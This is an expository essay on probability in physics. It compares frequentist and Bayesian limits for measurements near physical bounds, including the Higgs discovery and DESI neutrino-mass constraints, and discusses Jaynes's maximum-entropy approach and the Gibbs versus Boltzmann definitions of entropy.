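De Finetti's theorem answers the objection that measuring a half-life makes no sense if probabilities are credences. It doesn't explain why treating radium nuclei as exchangeable leads to successful predictions. Many physicists think that explaining this requires an objective chance, but de Finetti didn't. Both can use the same formula, so the theorem can't show who is right.

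### A mass that reads below zero

Most measurements in physics are of quantities such as masses, and probabilities appear in their margins of error. According to Cowan's *Data analysis* (2007), frequentists assign probabilities only to data, never to hypotheses or parameter values. The International Union of Crystallography (1997) noted that most physical scientists argue in frequentist terms but handle their data in a more Bayesian way. Its example is the phrase "the probable value of a parameter", which is meaningful only if probabilities can be credences.

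With plenty of data and only vague prior opinions, the two approaches usually give nearly the same numbers. The numbers differ more when a measurement falls near a physical limit. Suppose someone weighs a speck of dust on a balance whose random error follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of one unit. The reading is −2, even though the true mass $\mu$ can't be negative.

A frequentist reports a confidence interval. A method of calculating intervals has 90% confidence if 90% of the intervals it produces in a long run of experiments would contain the true mass, whatever that mass is. The usual method for an upper limit is to add 1.28 to the reading, because a reading falls more than 1.28 below the true value only 10% of the time. Here the frequentist would report that the mass is less than −0.72, which is impossible.

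The method is supposed to be wrong 10% of the time, so it hasn't broken down. Feldman and Cousins point out in *A Unified Approach to the Classical Statistical Analysis of Small Signals* that the experimenter knows this is one of those times, which they call "not very comforting". Like the acceptances of de Finetti's inspector, the usual upper limit is wrong every time the reading is −2, however rarely the method errs overall.

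A Bayesian reports a credible interval, a range that contains the mass with a stated credence. Combining the reading with a prior that is flat over all masses from zero up gives a credence curve shaped like the part of a bell curve centred on −2 that lies above zero. This tail has an area of 0.0228, and 90% of that area lies below 0.84, so the Bayesian is 90% sure that the mass is less than 0.84.

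This answer is never absurd, but it depends on the prior. If the prior is flat over the *square* of the mass, the limit is 1.26. A prior proportional to $1/\mu$, which statisticians often recommend for positive quantities, doesn't work here because it would put all the credence at zero. The credible interval also lacks the frequentist property, because if the true mass is zero, the flat-prior limit will be above it in every experiment rather than in 90% of them.

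Feldman and Cousins found a frequentist method that never gives an impossible answer. They begin with a possible mass and choose a range of readings that would have a probability of 90% if that were the true mass. The interval for an actual reading then contains every mass whose range includes it. Neyman invented this procedure in the 1930s, and it guarantees the right long-run success rate however one chooses the ranges. Feldman and Cousins choose them by comparing two probabilities for each reading:

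$$R = \frac{P(\text{reading} \mid \mu)}{P(\text{reading} \mid \mu_{\text{best}})}$$

Here $\mu_{\text{best}}$ is the physically possible mass that best fits the reading, which is zero for any negative reading. Feldman and Cousins add readings to the range in order of decreasing $R$ until the total probability reaches 90%. A reading of −2 is improbable for every possible mass, but it is not much less probable for a small mass than for a mass of zero, so the range for a small mass includes it. The range for a mass of 0.40 runs from −2.0 to about 1.7, and the range for any larger mass excludes −2. Their table therefore gives an interval from 0 to 0.40 for that reading.

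| Method | 90% upper limit for a reading of −2 |
|---|---|
| Usual confidence limit | −0.72 |
| Feldman and Cousins | 0.40 |
| Flat prior on the mass | 0.84 |
| Flat prior on the mass squared | 1.26 |

Many physicists used to wait until they had seen the data, then report an upper limit if the result was small and a two-sided interval if it was large. For some values of the quantity being measured, their "90%" intervals contained the true value only 85% of the time. Feldman and Cousins's method also solves this problem, because its intervals change from one kind to the other automatically.

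Some people find it unfair that a reading of −2 gives a limit of 0.40 while a reading of 0 gives 1.64, because an experimenter whose balance happens to read far too low seems to learn more than a colleague whose reading is closer to the truth. Feldman and Cousins trace this complaint to the habit of treating a limit as a statement of belief. The interval from 0 to 0.40 comes from a method with a 90% success rate, but that doesn't mean anyone should be 90% sure of it. They recommend that experimenters publish their limit alongside the average limit they would expect if there were nothing to detect. They think Bayesian reasoning is probably how scientists do and should make decisions, but they want published results to be free of any one person's prior, and they see little value in priors meant to represent ignorance.

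### Five sigma and the Higgs boson

In July 2012, two teams at the Large Hadron Collider announced a new particle with about 133 times the mass of a proton. It appeared to be the Higgs boson, which theorists had predicted in 1964. Each team had found more collisions of certain kinds than known processes should produce, an excess of about five standard deviations, or "five sigma".

If there were no new particle, random fluctuations would produce an excess at least that large in about one experiment out of 3.5 million. This is the probability of the data assuming no particle, not the probability that there is no particle given the data, so it doesn't mean there was only one chance in 3.5 million that the particle didn't exist. Cowan remarks that, as a frequency, the probability that the Higgs boson exists is either 0% or 100%, and we may not know which. Writing five years before the discovery,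 Cowan thought 50% could be a perfectly reasonable credence.

To calculate a credence after the discovery, we need to know how many times better the data fit a new particle than a fluctuation. For an excess of five sigma with bell-curve errors, this factor is at most $e^{12.5}$, or about 270,000, and it is that large only if the theory predicted an excess of exactly the observed size. With that maximum factor, someone who began with a credence of 50% in a new particle would now have a credence of about one in 270,000 that the excess was a fluctuation, while someone who began with a credence of one in a million in a new particle would now be only about 21% sure of it.

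Physicists had good reasons to expect a Higgs boson, so most of them were convinced. But most suspected an error in 2011, when the OPERA experiment in Italy reported, at six sigma, that neutrinos had arrived from Geneva slightly sooner than light would have. The team later found a loose fibre-optic cable. A significance level allows only for the errors that the experimenters include in their calculation.

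Five sigma is a strict standard partly because of such mistakes, and partly because physicists look in many places. If they search a wide range of masses, a large fluctuation somewhere is more likely than one at a mass they chose in advance. The 2012 result didn't establish that the new particle was the Higgs boson of the standard theory. Physicists became confident of that after further measuring its spin and how it decays.

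### Weighing neutrinos with one universe

Neutrinos are extremely light particles that come in three types. They can change type as they travel, and how quickly they do so depends on the differences between their squared masses. From these differences, physicists have worked out that the three masses must add up to at least 0.059 electronvolts (eV) (Chebat, Yèche and colleagues, 2025, *Cosmological neutrino mass*). By comparison, an electron's mass is about 511,000 eV.

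Cosmologists can set an upper limit on the sum of the neutrino masses. Neutrinos behaved like radiation in the early universe and like ordinary matter later, so their mass affects how the universe expanded. The Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI) in Arizona measures the expansion by mapping millions of galaxies, and cosmologists combine its results with observations of the cosmic microwave background, the radiation left over from the early universe.

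In *Constraints on Neutrino Physics from DESI DR2 BAO and DR1 Full Shape*, Elbers, Aviles and colleagues (2025) analysed the same data in both ways. For the frequentist analysis, they fixed the total neutrino mass at a series of values and adjusted the rest of the model to fit the data as well as possible at each one. They then drew a parabola through the results. Its minimum, which marks the best-fitting mass, was at −0.036 eV, with a standard deviation of 0.043 eV. The best-fitting mass was therefore 0.84 standard deviations below zero, a negative reading like the dust speck's.

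Their upper limits, at 95%, depend on the statistical method and on the cosmological model.

| Model | Feldman and Cousins | Bayesian, flat prior from zero |
|---|---|---|
| Standard cosmology | 0.053 eV | 0.064 eV |
| Dark energy that changes over time | 0.177 eV | 0.163 eV |

In the standard model, the frequentist limit is below 0.059 eV and seems to contradict the laboratory experiments, while the Bayesian limit is just above 0.059 eV. Both limits come from the same data, and the methods for the dust speck reproduce them almost exactly from −0.036 and 0.043. If dark energy (whatever is making the expansion speed up) changes over time, the best fit is at 0.024 eV, and the limits differ by less than a tenth. *Cosmological implications of DESI DR2 BAO measurements* (2025), which uses data from a different telescope for part of the microwave background, reports the same pattern. Its frequentist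 limits are lower by up to 0.013 eV in the standard model, and the two methods agree to within 0.001 eV when dark energy can change.

A well-informed person should not believe the Bayesian limit of 0.064 eV. If we approximate the result by the tail of a bell curve, about 93% of the credence is on totals below 0.059 eV, which the laboratory experiments exclude. When Elbers and colleagues started the prior at 0.059 eV instead of zero, the limit rose to 0.105 eV. The more recent *Constraints on the Sum of Neutrino Masses* (2026) obtains a limit of 0.052 eV with a prior that starts at zero, and a limit 0.03 to 0.04 eV higher with one that starts at 0.06 eV.

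The prior that starts at zero is still useful for checking whether cosmological and laboratory results agree. Some cosmologists also let the total neutrino mass go negative for this check. *The Cosmological Parameters (2025)* (2026) notes that the data then favour a "negative neutrino mass". Nobody thinks neutrinos have negative mass, so this result is a sign of another problem, such as an undetected error in the data or a mistaken assumption about dark energy. In the analysis by Elbers and colleagues, the conflict with the laboratory minimum reaches three sigma when negative values are allowed.

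The two methods also treat the model's other quantities differently. For each neutrino mass, a frequentist chooses the values that best fit the data, while a Bayesian averages over the possible values. If a large neutrino mass fits the data well, but only for a narrow range of the other quantities, averaging makes that mass less probable. *Neutrino mass limits and decaying dark matter* (2026) describes an extreme case where dark matter can decay and the analysis considers only the expansion of the universe. The Bayesian method gives an upper limit on the neutrino mass and the frequentist method gives none, because the Bayesian limit came entirely from the prior. When the two methods agree, as they do in *Dark energy perturbations and the robustness of cosmological neutrino-mass constraints* (2026), their agreement is good evidence that the result doesn't come from averaging.

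A 95% confidence level refers to repeated experiments, but there is only one universe to observe. Part of the uncertainty comes from the instruments, and astronomers could in principle measure the same galaxies again. Another part comes from where the galaxies happen to be. The standard theory predicts the statistical properties of the early universe's irregularities, not their exact pattern, so a frequentist has to imagine other universes with the same laws and neutrino masses but different patterns. Cosmologists simulate such universes on computers. *DESI DR2 Results IV* (2026), an analysis of light absorbed by distant hydrogen, uses two sets of these simulations to check its methods and increases one of its error estimates as a result. The simulations are a modern version of Gibbs's imaginary copies, and their frequencies likewise depend on the probabilities that somebody programmed in.

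A frequentist can avoid imaginary universes by counting other real measurements. If physicists use sound 95% methods to measure many different things, about 95% of their intervals will be right, and the neutrino limit is one of those intervals. This is a good reason to trust the methods in general. But Joe's problem returns, because the neutrino limit also belongs to the smaller group of limits from readings below zero, which may have a different success rate.

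A Bayesian can have a credence about neutrino masses without any repetition, as Laplace did about the mass of Saturn. But the Bayesian calculation uses the same probabilities for the pattern of irregularities, so those probabilities must be reasonable credences about a pattern that occurred only once. More data can't always make up for having only one pattern to observe. The broadest variations in the microwave background have only five independent components across the whole sky, so even a perfect telescope would leave an uncertainty of about 60% in their underlying strength. A frequentist interprets this uncertainty as the spread among unobservable universes, while a Bayesian interprets it as the limit on what one can learn from five numbers.

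## Statistical mechanics as inference from incomplete information

In 1957 Jaynes proposed doing without Gibbs's imaginary copies of a gas. In his view, a physicist knows a few large-scale facts about a single gas, and Gibbs's density $\rho$ describes how strongly a reasonable person with that knowledge should expect each microstate. Jaynes claimed that the standard rules of statistical mechanics follow from this idea and a correct list of the possible states.

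Jaynes took the mathematics from the American engineer Claude Shannon, who published a theory of communication in 1948. Holmes writes in *Jaynes and the Principle of Maximum Entropy* that Jaynes came across Shannon's work in the Princeton library as a graduate student, and later ranked it as the most important work by any scientist since the Dirac equation.

### Measuring uncertainty

Shannon wanted a single number for how uncertain a set of probabilities leaves someone. It should change smoothly with the probabilities and grow with the number of equally probable options. It should also add up in stages, so that learning whether a die landed odd or even, and then which of the three remaining faces came up, removes as much uncertainty as learning the face directly. Up to a choice of units, only one formula does all this:

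$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

For a fair die $H$ is $\ln 6$, about 1.79, and for a known result it is zero. (*The Art of Probability Assignment* (2012) objects that other measures, due to Alfréd Rényi, are equally reasonable. Those measures drop the rule about stages.)

Under Jaynes's principle of maximum entropy, you choose the probabilities that fit what you know and have the largest entropy $H$. *Generalized information and entropy measures in physics* (2009) justifies this on the grounds that anyone who chose a smaller $H$ would be relying on a further belief, which they should have included with the rest of the information.

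Jaynes illustrated the principle in 1962 with a die. Someone throws it a very large number of times, tells you only that the average was 4.5, where a fair die would give 3.5, and asks what probability you should give each face on the next throw. Giving four and five a probability of 1/2 each matches the average, but the $H$ of that assignment is only 0.69, and nothing you were told rules out a six.

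To find the maximum, take any probabilities that average 4.5. Move a small amount $2\delta$ away from the two, and give $\delta$ each to the one and the three. The total and the average stay the same, while $H$ changes by

$$\delta\,(2\ln p_2 - \ln p_1 - \ln p_3)$$

Unless this is zero, either the shift or its reverse would increase $H$. So at the maximum, $p_2/p_1 = p_3/p_2$. The same holds for any three neighbouring faces, so each probability is a fixed multiple of the one before. For an average of 4.5, the multiple is about 1.45, and the probabilities rise from 0.054 for a one to 0.347 for a six.

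Other answers are also sensible. In *The Brandeis Dice Problem & Statistical Mechanics*, van Enk (2014) supposes the die has an unknown chance of landing on each face, and works with credences about those chances. One of van Enk's solutions maximises the uncertainty about the chances. The other starts from a flat prior over them and applies Bayes' theorem to an endless series of throws that averages 4.5.

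| Face | Jaynes | Maximum entropy over chances | Bayes' theorem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.054 | 0.068 | 0.062 |
| 2 | 0.079 | 0.083 | 0.078 |
| 3 | 0.114 | 0.106 | 0.103 |
| 4 | 0.165 | 0.145 | 0.153 |
| 5 | 0.240 | 0.218 | 0.262 |
| 6 | 0.347 | 0.380 | 0.342 |

The differences are small compared with the uncertainty about the chances themselves, which for a six has a standard deviation of about 0.2 in both of van Enk's solutions. That uncertainty raises the probability of two sixes in a row, for the same reason as with Myrvold's two coin tosses. In the Bayesian solution the probability is 0.155, whereas squaring the 0.342 for a single six gives 0.117. Jaynes conceded that the maximum-entropy solution covers only a single throw. The methods disagree even when the average is exactly 3.5. Jaynes's method gives every face a probability of 1/6, but Bayes' theorem gives 0.141 each for one and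 six and 0.193 each for three and four.

### From a die to a gas

For a gas, the possible states replace the faces and their energies $E_i$ replace the spots. Suppose the physicist knows only the average energy $U$. The method of Lagrange multipliers deals with every possible shift of probability at once. It looks for the point where

$$H - \alpha \sum_i p_i - \beta \sum_i p_i E_i$$

stops changing as any one $p_i$ varies slightly. The multipliers $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants, one for each thing that has to stay fixed. Setting the rate of change to zero gives $-\ln p_i - 1 - \alpha - \beta E_i = 0$, and so

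$$p_i = \frac{e^{-\beta E_i}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_i e^{-\beta E_i}$$

Dividing by $Z$, the partition function, makes the probabilities add up to 1, and the known average fixes $\beta$ through $U = -\,d\ln Z/d\beta$. With $\beta = 1/kT$ this is Gibbs's canonical distribution. (For the die, $\beta$ is −0.37, because the high faces are the more probable ones.)

A gas of $10^{23}$ molecules leaves almost no room for disagreement, unlike a six-sided die. The energy of a simple gas is a sum of $N$ nearly independent contributions, so its average grows in proportion to $N$ and its spread only in proportion to $\sqrt{N}$. The relative spread is $\sqrt{2/(3N)}$, which is 8% for a hundred atoms, 0.08% for a million, and negligible for a real gas. A physicist who knows almost nothing about the individual molecules can therefore predict the pressure with great confidence. Van Enk's two solutions for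 dice also converge as the number of sides increases.

Counting leads to the same formula, but it justifies Jaynes's method better for the gas than for the die meant to illustrate it. Of all the possible sequences of 1,000 throws that average 4.5, nearly all have shares close to Jaynes's probabilities. There are more than $10^{390}$ times as many sequences with Jaynes's shares as with half fours and half fives. Someone who considers all sequences equally probable, and then learns the average, should therefore expect Jaynes's shares *among those throws*. But this person must still give each face 1/6 on the next throw, because if all sequences are equally probable, past throws are no evidence about future ones. This problem doesn't arise for the gas, because the question is about one of the same molecules that share the given total energy.

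### When predictions fail

Jaynes concluded that if the rules of statistical mechanics are rules of inference, they need no support from experiment. In his view, they give the best estimates possible from the information available, "whether or not the results agree with experiment". A wrong prediction shows that the information was incomplete or mistaken.

In a later paper, Jaynes applied the principle to 20,000 throws of a real die, which the Swiss astronomer Rudolf Wolf had recorded in the nineteenth century. The average was 3.598. From that average alone, the principle predicts probabilities that rise steadily from the one to the six, with 0.169 for a four. Fours were actually the rarest result, at 0.142, about ten standard deviations below the prediction, and threes were nearly as rare. Jaynes inferred that the die was slightly too long along the axis joining those two faces. Adding a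 second constraint for this removed most of the discrepancy.

In a more important failure, classical statistical mechanics predicts that a nitrogen molecule has a heat capacity of $\frac{7}{2}k$, but the measured value at room temperature is about $\frac{5}{2}k$. The mistake was in the list of states, which allowed the molecule to vibrate with any energy. Its vibrations can have only certain energies, and at room temperature a collision rarely supplies enough to raise them from the lowest level to the next. Jaynes saw such failures as clues to new physics, which in this case was quantum theory.

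The rule can be valid even when its conclusions are false, just as a valid argument in logic can have a false conclusion if one of its premises is false. Experiments test the rule together with a list of states and a choice of constraints, so a successful prediction doesn't confirm the rule separately from them. A physicist who always blames the constraints when a prediction fails will never have to give up the rule.

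### What counts as information

The derivation specifies the energy as an average. This is strange, because an average over $\rho$ is a feature of someone's credences, while a measurement gives a single number. Igelspacher, Tumulka and Vogel (2026), in *Grand-Canonical Typicality*, imagine someone who has lost a car and knows only that it is at latitude 50° north. This person should look along that circle of latitude. It would be absurd to spread credence over other latitudes so that the average came to 50°. Similarly, someone who knows the energy of an isolated gas should consider only microstates with that energy. If these microstates are equally probable, their distribution is the one Gibbs called microcanonical.

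The objection is right about the car, but the principle can accommodate that case. Maximising $H$ over the states with a known energy gives the microcanonical distribution. The canonical distribution is harder to justify. The French physicist Roger Balian suggested that averages make sense for a small part of a larger system, because there are many such parts and their energies differ. Igelspacher and colleagues answer that physicists should then derive the canonical distribution from the larger system, and that maximising entropy adds nothing.

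That derivation is short. Let a small system exchange energy with a bath of $N$ atoms, and let all states of the whole with total energy $E$ be equally probable. If the small system has energy $\varepsilon$, the bath has $E - \varepsilon$, and the number of states open to it is roughly proportional to $(E-\varepsilon)^{3N/2}$. Compared with $\varepsilon = 0$, this is smaller by a factor of

$$\left(1 - \frac{\varepsilon}{E}\right)^{3N/2} \approx e^{-3N\varepsilon/2E} = e^{-\varepsilon/kT}$$

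since the bath's energy is about $\frac{3}{2}NkT$. The exponential comes from the bath having fewer states when it has less energy, and nobody needs to know an average.

The physicist Ariel Caticha, who supports Jaynes's programme, accepts in *Lectures on Probability, Entropy, and Statistical Physics* (2008) that people usually don't know the expected energy of a system, but argues that it is the quantity they *should* know. Constraining the expected energy gives the right family of distributions, and an experimenter then infers its value, for instance from a thermometer. This is a sensible account of what physicists do, but it changes the programme by making the choice of constraint depend on which quantities are physically relevant to a gas.

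Van Enk explains that energy is useful information about an isolated gas because the gas conserves it. Collisions would change the sum of the fourth powers of the molecules' momenta almost at once, so a measurement of that sum would be out of date before anyone could use it. *Law without law or "just" limit theorems?* (2018) describes Jaynes's outlook as "radically anti-dynamical" and counts the canonical distribution as its only relevant success in physics. Counting only one success is a little harsh, because adding average particle numbers gives another of Gibbs's standard distributions. But these successes all use conserved quantities, and the laws of motion determine which quantities are conserved.

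The maximum entropy principle also needs a way of counting states. In the lecture notes *The Okinawa Lectures on Entropy* (2026), Landsman treats Shannon's measure as a special case of relative entropy, which compares a distribution with a prior. Shannon's measure assumes a uniform prior, so we again have to choose which variable it is uniform over. Suppose we know only the average energy of the molecules in a simple gas. Maximum entropy predicts that 4% of the molecules have less than a tenth of the average energy if the prior is uniform over momentum, and 9.5% if it is uniform over energy. The 4% figure agrees with real gases.

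Jaynesians have good reasons to start from Liouville measure, which is uniform over position and momentum. The motion preserves it, so someone who starts with a uniform density and learns nothing new will still have a uniform density later. This doesn't single it out, because the motion also preserves any density that depends only on energy. Quantum mechanics provides a better reason. It implies that each molecule has one state for every volume $h^3$ of its own six-dimensional phase space, where $h$ is Planck's constant, so counting states amounts to measuring Liouville volume. *Classical and Quantum Mechanics via Lie algebras* (2008) concludes that Jaynes's reading is appropriate only with this prior, and only if the physicist has accurate averages for all the relevant quantities. Jaynes could agree about the prior, since he always held that physics must supply the list of states. But then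 the principle of indifference isn't enough to determine the probabilities, which depend as much on mechanics as on ignorance.

### Why the best guesses come true

Igelspacher and colleagues also complain that subjective probabilities can't deal with events that nobody observed, such as the formation of stars before there were people. Taken literally, this is wrong, because a physicist today can have credences about ancient stars, just as Laplace did about Saturn. The better question is why gases and stars behave as a well-informed person would expect, when their behavior doesn't depend on anyone's expectations.

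Jaynes's first answer is that the predictions are sharp. Nearly all the microstates that fit the constraints give the same pressure, so it rarely matters which one the gas is in. Jaynes later added an argument from repeatability. If experimenters control only the volume and energy and get the same pressure every time, then the details they didn't control can't affect the pressure, and volume and energy must be enough to predict it.

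This reply is strong where experiments have already shown that a result is repeatable, but it doesn't explain why so many results are repeatable. "Nearly all" is measured by Liouville volume, and a gas could in principle always start in one of the exceptions. Igelspacher and colleagues prefer to define a system in thermal equilibrium as one that behaves like the overwhelming majority of microstates with its energy, which doesn't refer to knowledge. This is fine as a definition, but it can't guarantee that real gases reach equilibrium. Both sides also need the fact that systems in nature rarely start in exceptional microstates.

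### Averages over time

An older physical reading gets its probabilities from the behaviour of one system over time. Frigg and Werndl (2018) report in *Can Somebody Please Say What Gibbsian Statistical Mechanics Says?* that about two thirds of some thirty textbooks explicitly state that a measurement on a system in equilibrium gives the average over Gibbs's ensemble. They call this the averaging principle. Its usual justification has three steps.

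1. A measurement takes very long compared with molecular collisions, so the instrument records an average over time that is close to the average over infinite time.
2. The system is ergodic, meaning that for almost all starting states, the infinite-time average of any quantity equals its average over the ensemble.
3. The exceptional starting states are negligible.

A weight on a frictionless spring satisfies the second step. It spends one third of its time within half its maximum displacement, and if we spread imaginary copies evenly over the states with its energy, one third of them are also within that distance. The probability of 1/3 is then a fact about the spring and doesn't depend on what anyone knows.

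A system of two unconnected springs isn't ergodic. If all the energy starts in the first spring, it stays there, although the copies in the ensemble have, on average, half of it in the second spring. Real gases are far more complicated, and proving that one is ergodic is very hard. Even if it is, a typical gas would need vastly longer than the age of the universe to sample all the regions open to it.

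The first step is weaker still. A measurement that lasts for billions of collisions need not approximate an infinite-time average. An infinite average doesn't depend on when it begins, so if instruments recorded it, nobody could watch a gas spread through a box. The measured pressure on the right-hand wall would have its final value from the start. The account therefore can't explain how gases behave away from equilibrium, which is most of what needs explaining. The third step also relies on Liouville measure to call the exceptions negligible, and von Mises's warning about sets of measure zero applies here too.

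The British physicist David Lavis has defended an objectivist account of probability that doesn't require the whole system to be ergodic. The states with a given energy can divide into regions that no trajectory leaves, and the motion can be ergodic within each region. With two springs, for example, each way of sharing the energy between them can define a region. The probability of a result is then the fraction of time the system would spend producing it while moving through its own region. This gives a single gas or pair of springs an objective probability. But a physicist who doesn't know which region a system is in also needs probabilities for the regions, and time averages can't supply them because the system never leaves its own.

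### Bare probabilism

Wallace (2024), in *What Gibbsian Statistical Mechanics Says*, defends a simpler reading, which Frigg and Werndl had named "bare probabilism". On this reading, Gibbs's method consists only of using the density $\rho$ to give the probabilities of events. It doesn't need a collection of copies of the system or a long time. Averages have no special status, since they are good predictions only when the distribution is narrow.

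A magnet illustrates the advantage. Below a certain temperature, a piece of iron in no external magnetic field can be magnetised up or down, and in a simple model $\rho$ gives each direction a probability of 1/2. The average magnetisation is zero, a value almost no measurement would find, so the averaging principle fails even though $\rho$ gives the probabilities we want. In *When do Gibbsian phase averages and Boltzmannian equilibrium values agree?*, Werndl and Frigg identify three conditions, any one of which would make a system's equilibrium value close to the ensemble average, and stress that systems don't satisfy them trivially.

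Frigg and Werndl nevertheless consider bare probabilism incomplete, and they add an account of how the measured value fluctuates over time in a single system. Wallace thinks the theory already covers repeated measurements, because the density and the laws of motion give joint probabilities for results at different times. For the magnet, "up now and up a second later" has a probability of almost 1/2, and "up now and down a second later" has a probability of almost 0. Repeated measurements on one magnet will therefore nearly all agree, even though $\rho$ gives up and down a probability of 1/2 each. In a gas, by contrast, the small fluctuations of pressure at well-separated times are almost independent, so by the law of large numbers the frequencies of the measured values will very probably match the probabilities given by $\rho$.

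Their other main objection is that $\rho$ can't give the right probabilities for all events at all times. At the moment someone removes a partition confining a gas to the left half of its box, the gas is certain to be in that half, but the equilibrium density for the whole box gives this arrangement a probability of $(1/2)^N$. This objection would defeat a theory that had only equilibrium densities. Frigg and Werndl restrict their discussion to equilibrium, which they regard as the method's proper subject. Wallace describes mainstream physics as calculating how probabilities change as well as what they are at one time. On that description, the right density at the moment of release is confined to the left half. It then evolves until, as in Myrvold's account, the equilibrium density can be used in its place.

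Wallace's position in this exchange is stronger, since physicists use evolving densities all the time. But bare probabilism leaves open what kind of probability $\rho$ contains, and a Jaynesian can accept every calculation in it. The disagreement becomes clear when someone is misinformed. Suppose Alice believes that a gas reached equilibrium an hour ago, but a colleague removed the partition just before she came in. For Jaynes, the equilibrium density is the right one for Alice to use until she learns more. Someone who takes $\rho$ to describe objective probabilities would call it the wrong density for that gas, even if it was reasonable for Alice to choose it.

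## Whether entropy depends on what anyone knows

Alice's gas spreads through its box whether or not she knows that her colleague has removed the partition. In *Time and Chance* (2000), David Albert used a similar observation about melting ice to object to the credence reading. Suppose the probabilities for the microstates of ice in warm water express only our ignorance of which one is actual. Huggett's review of the book, also titled *Time and Chance*, spells out how we would then explain the melting. We would start with a statement about what we don't know, use Newton's laws to work out what we won't know ten minutes later, and translate the result into a description of water without ice. This fails to explain why the ice melts, because a change in our ignorance can't melt anything.

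The objection matters most for entropy, because on Jaynes's view entropy itself measures what someone doesn't know.

### Two definitions

Rudolf Clausius defined entropy in the 1860s in terms of heat. When a body at absolute temperature $T$ slowly takes in a small amount of heat $Q$, its entropy rises by $Q/T$. If 100 joules pass from water at 300 kelvin to ice at 273 kelvin, the water loses 0.333 joules per kelvin of entropy and the ice gains 0.366, so the total rises by 0.033. Heat flowing the other way would lower the total, which the second law forbids. Statistical mechanics needs a quantity that is defined in terms of molecules and behaves like Clausius's entropy.

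One candidate is the Gibbs entropy of a probability density $\rho$ over phase space:

$$S_G(\rho) = -k\int \rho(x)\,\ln\rho(x)\,dx$$

If $\rho$ is spread evenly over a region of volume $V$, its value there is $1/V$ and the formula gives $k\ln V$. In general, $S_G$ is roughly $k$ times the logarithm of the volume over which $\rho$ is spread. The other candidate is the Boltzmann entropy of an actual microstate $X$:

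$$S_B(X) = k\,\ln \mathrm{vol}\,\Gamma(X)$$

Here $\Gamma(X)$ is the macrostate that contains $X$. (The names don't mark out two camps very well. As Baldovin, Gradenigo and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the foundations of statistical mechanics*, Boltzmann also invented the ensembles that now carry Gibbs's labels.)

In equilibrium the two entropies are practically equal, because one macrostate fills nearly all the phase space available at a given energy. They differ while a gas is approaching equilibrium. Suppose $N = 10^{23}$ molecules start in the left half of a box, and $\rho$ is spread evenly over the microstates in which they are all there. At first $S_G$ and $S_B$ are equal. Once the gas has filled the box, its macrostate is $2^N$ times as large, so $S_B$ has risen by $Nk\ln 2$, or about 1 joule per kelvin. Clausius's entropy rises by the same amount.

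$S_G$ hasn't changed, because it is the average of $-k\ln\rho$ over the copies in the ensemble, and $\rho$ stays constant around each copy as it moves. The original region has stretched into the filaments that Myrvold described, but its total volume is the same.

The conservation of volume also helps to show that Boltzmann's entropy rarely falls. In *Gibbs and Boltzmann Entropy in Classical and Quantum Mechanics*, Goldstein, Lebowitz and colleagues (2019) note that macrostates usually differ so much in size that all those smaller than a given one have a tiny total volume compared with it. The set of microstates that starts in a macrostate keeps its volume as it evolves, so only a minute fraction of them can be in smaller macrostates at a later time.

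This doesn't yet show that the entropy will rise. Myrvold stresses that the enormous size of the equilibrium macrostate isn't enough, because the motion also has to carry the gas there. For a dilute gas of hard spheres, Oscar Lanford proved in the 1970s that nearly all the microstates in a macrostate evolve as Boltzmann's equation predicts, with rising entropy. His proof covered only about a fifth of the average time between a molecule's collisions. In 2024 Yu Deng, Zaher Hani and Xiao Ma extended it to any length of time over which Boltzmann's equation has a solution.

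### Jaynes's argument for the second law

If $S_G$ never changes, it is hard to see how it could be the entropy in the second law. Jaynes had an answer, which Wallace (2018), in *Inferential vs. Dynamical Conceptions of Physics*, sets out and criticises. In outline:

1. A physicist measures the energy and volume of a gas in equilibrium and chooses the density with the largest $S_G$ that fits them. Call this largest value $S$.
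2. The gas goes through some process. If the physicist's density follows the exact laws of motion, its entropy is still $S$.
3. The physicist now measures the new energy and volume, and chooses the density with the largest $S_G$ that fits *those*. The density from step 2 also fits them, so the new maximum can't be less than $S$.

Every step is valid, but the entropy increases only between steps 2 and 3, when the physicist replaces one density with another. The first density reflected everything the physicist knew, including that the gas had once been in the left half of the box. The second leaves out the gas's earlier location. As Wallace objects, the entropy seems to increase because the physicist discards information, and nothing need happen in the gas at that moment.

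Asher Peres pointed out that nobody knows the exact forces on the molecules, and Myrvold that nobody could calculate or store the evolved density. These are good reasons to discard the information about the left half and use the new density, but they don't explain why the new density's predictions come true. The predictions come true only if the discarded information has become irrelevant to any measurement people can make, which depends on how the molecules move.

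In 1965 Jaynes gave a second argument, which doesn't involve forgetting. Suppose a process reliably takes a gas from one macrostate to another whenever experimenters repeat it. Then practically all the microstates in the first macrostate must end up in the second. Since this set of microstates keeps its volume as it evolves, the second macrostate must be at least as large as the first. This argument is much better, and Goldstein and colleagues, who count Jaynes as an opponent, use the same reasoning for Boltzmann's entropy. It shows that repeatable processes can't lower the entropy, without referring to anyone's beliefs.

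### The heater

Goldstein and colleagues make three criticisms of the view that a gas's entropy is the Gibbs entropy of someone's credences. For the first, they imagine an isolated room with a battery-powered heater that may be on or off. If it is off, the room's entropy stays at its initial value, $S_1$. If it is on, then after ten minutes the battery has run down, the air is warmer and the entropy has risen to $S_3$. Alice doesn't know whether the heater is on, so she gives each possibility a credence of 1/2.

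Suppose the two macrostates have phase-space volumes $V_1$ and $V_3$, and Alice spreads her credence evenly within each. Her density is $1/(2V_1)$ in one and $1/(2V_3)$ in the other, so

$$S_G = -k\left[\tfrac12\ln\frac{1}{2V_1} + \tfrac12\ln\frac{1}{2V_3}\right] = \frac{S_1+S_3}{2} + k\ln 2$$

The last term is about $10^{-23}$ joules per kelvin, far too small to measure. The error comes from the other terms. If the battery can release 10,000 joules into a room at 300 kelvin, $S_3$ is about 33 joules per kelvin above $S_1$. Alice's value is halfway between them, so it is wrong by nearly 17 joules per kelvin whether the heater is on or off.

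Reading $\rho$ as a frequency doesn't solve the problem. If a coin toss determines whether a mechanism switches on the heater, and someone repeats the procedure many times, the resulting collection of rooms has the same density and the same Gibbs entropy. Yet half the rooms have entropy $S_1$, the other half have $S_3$, and none has the value the formula gives.

A follower of Jaynes can reply that Alice has misapplied the formula. Jaynes's entropy is a function of measured quantities such as energy and volume, and Alice hasn't looked at the thermometer. She should say that the entropy is either $S_1$ or $S_3$, with a credence of 1/2 in each. This reply is sensible, but it implies that the room has a definite entropy that Alice doesn't know. If she knew the macrostate and spread her credence evenly over it, $S_G$ would equal $S_B$ exactly. Goldstein and colleagues therefore see no need to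 define the entropy through her credences.

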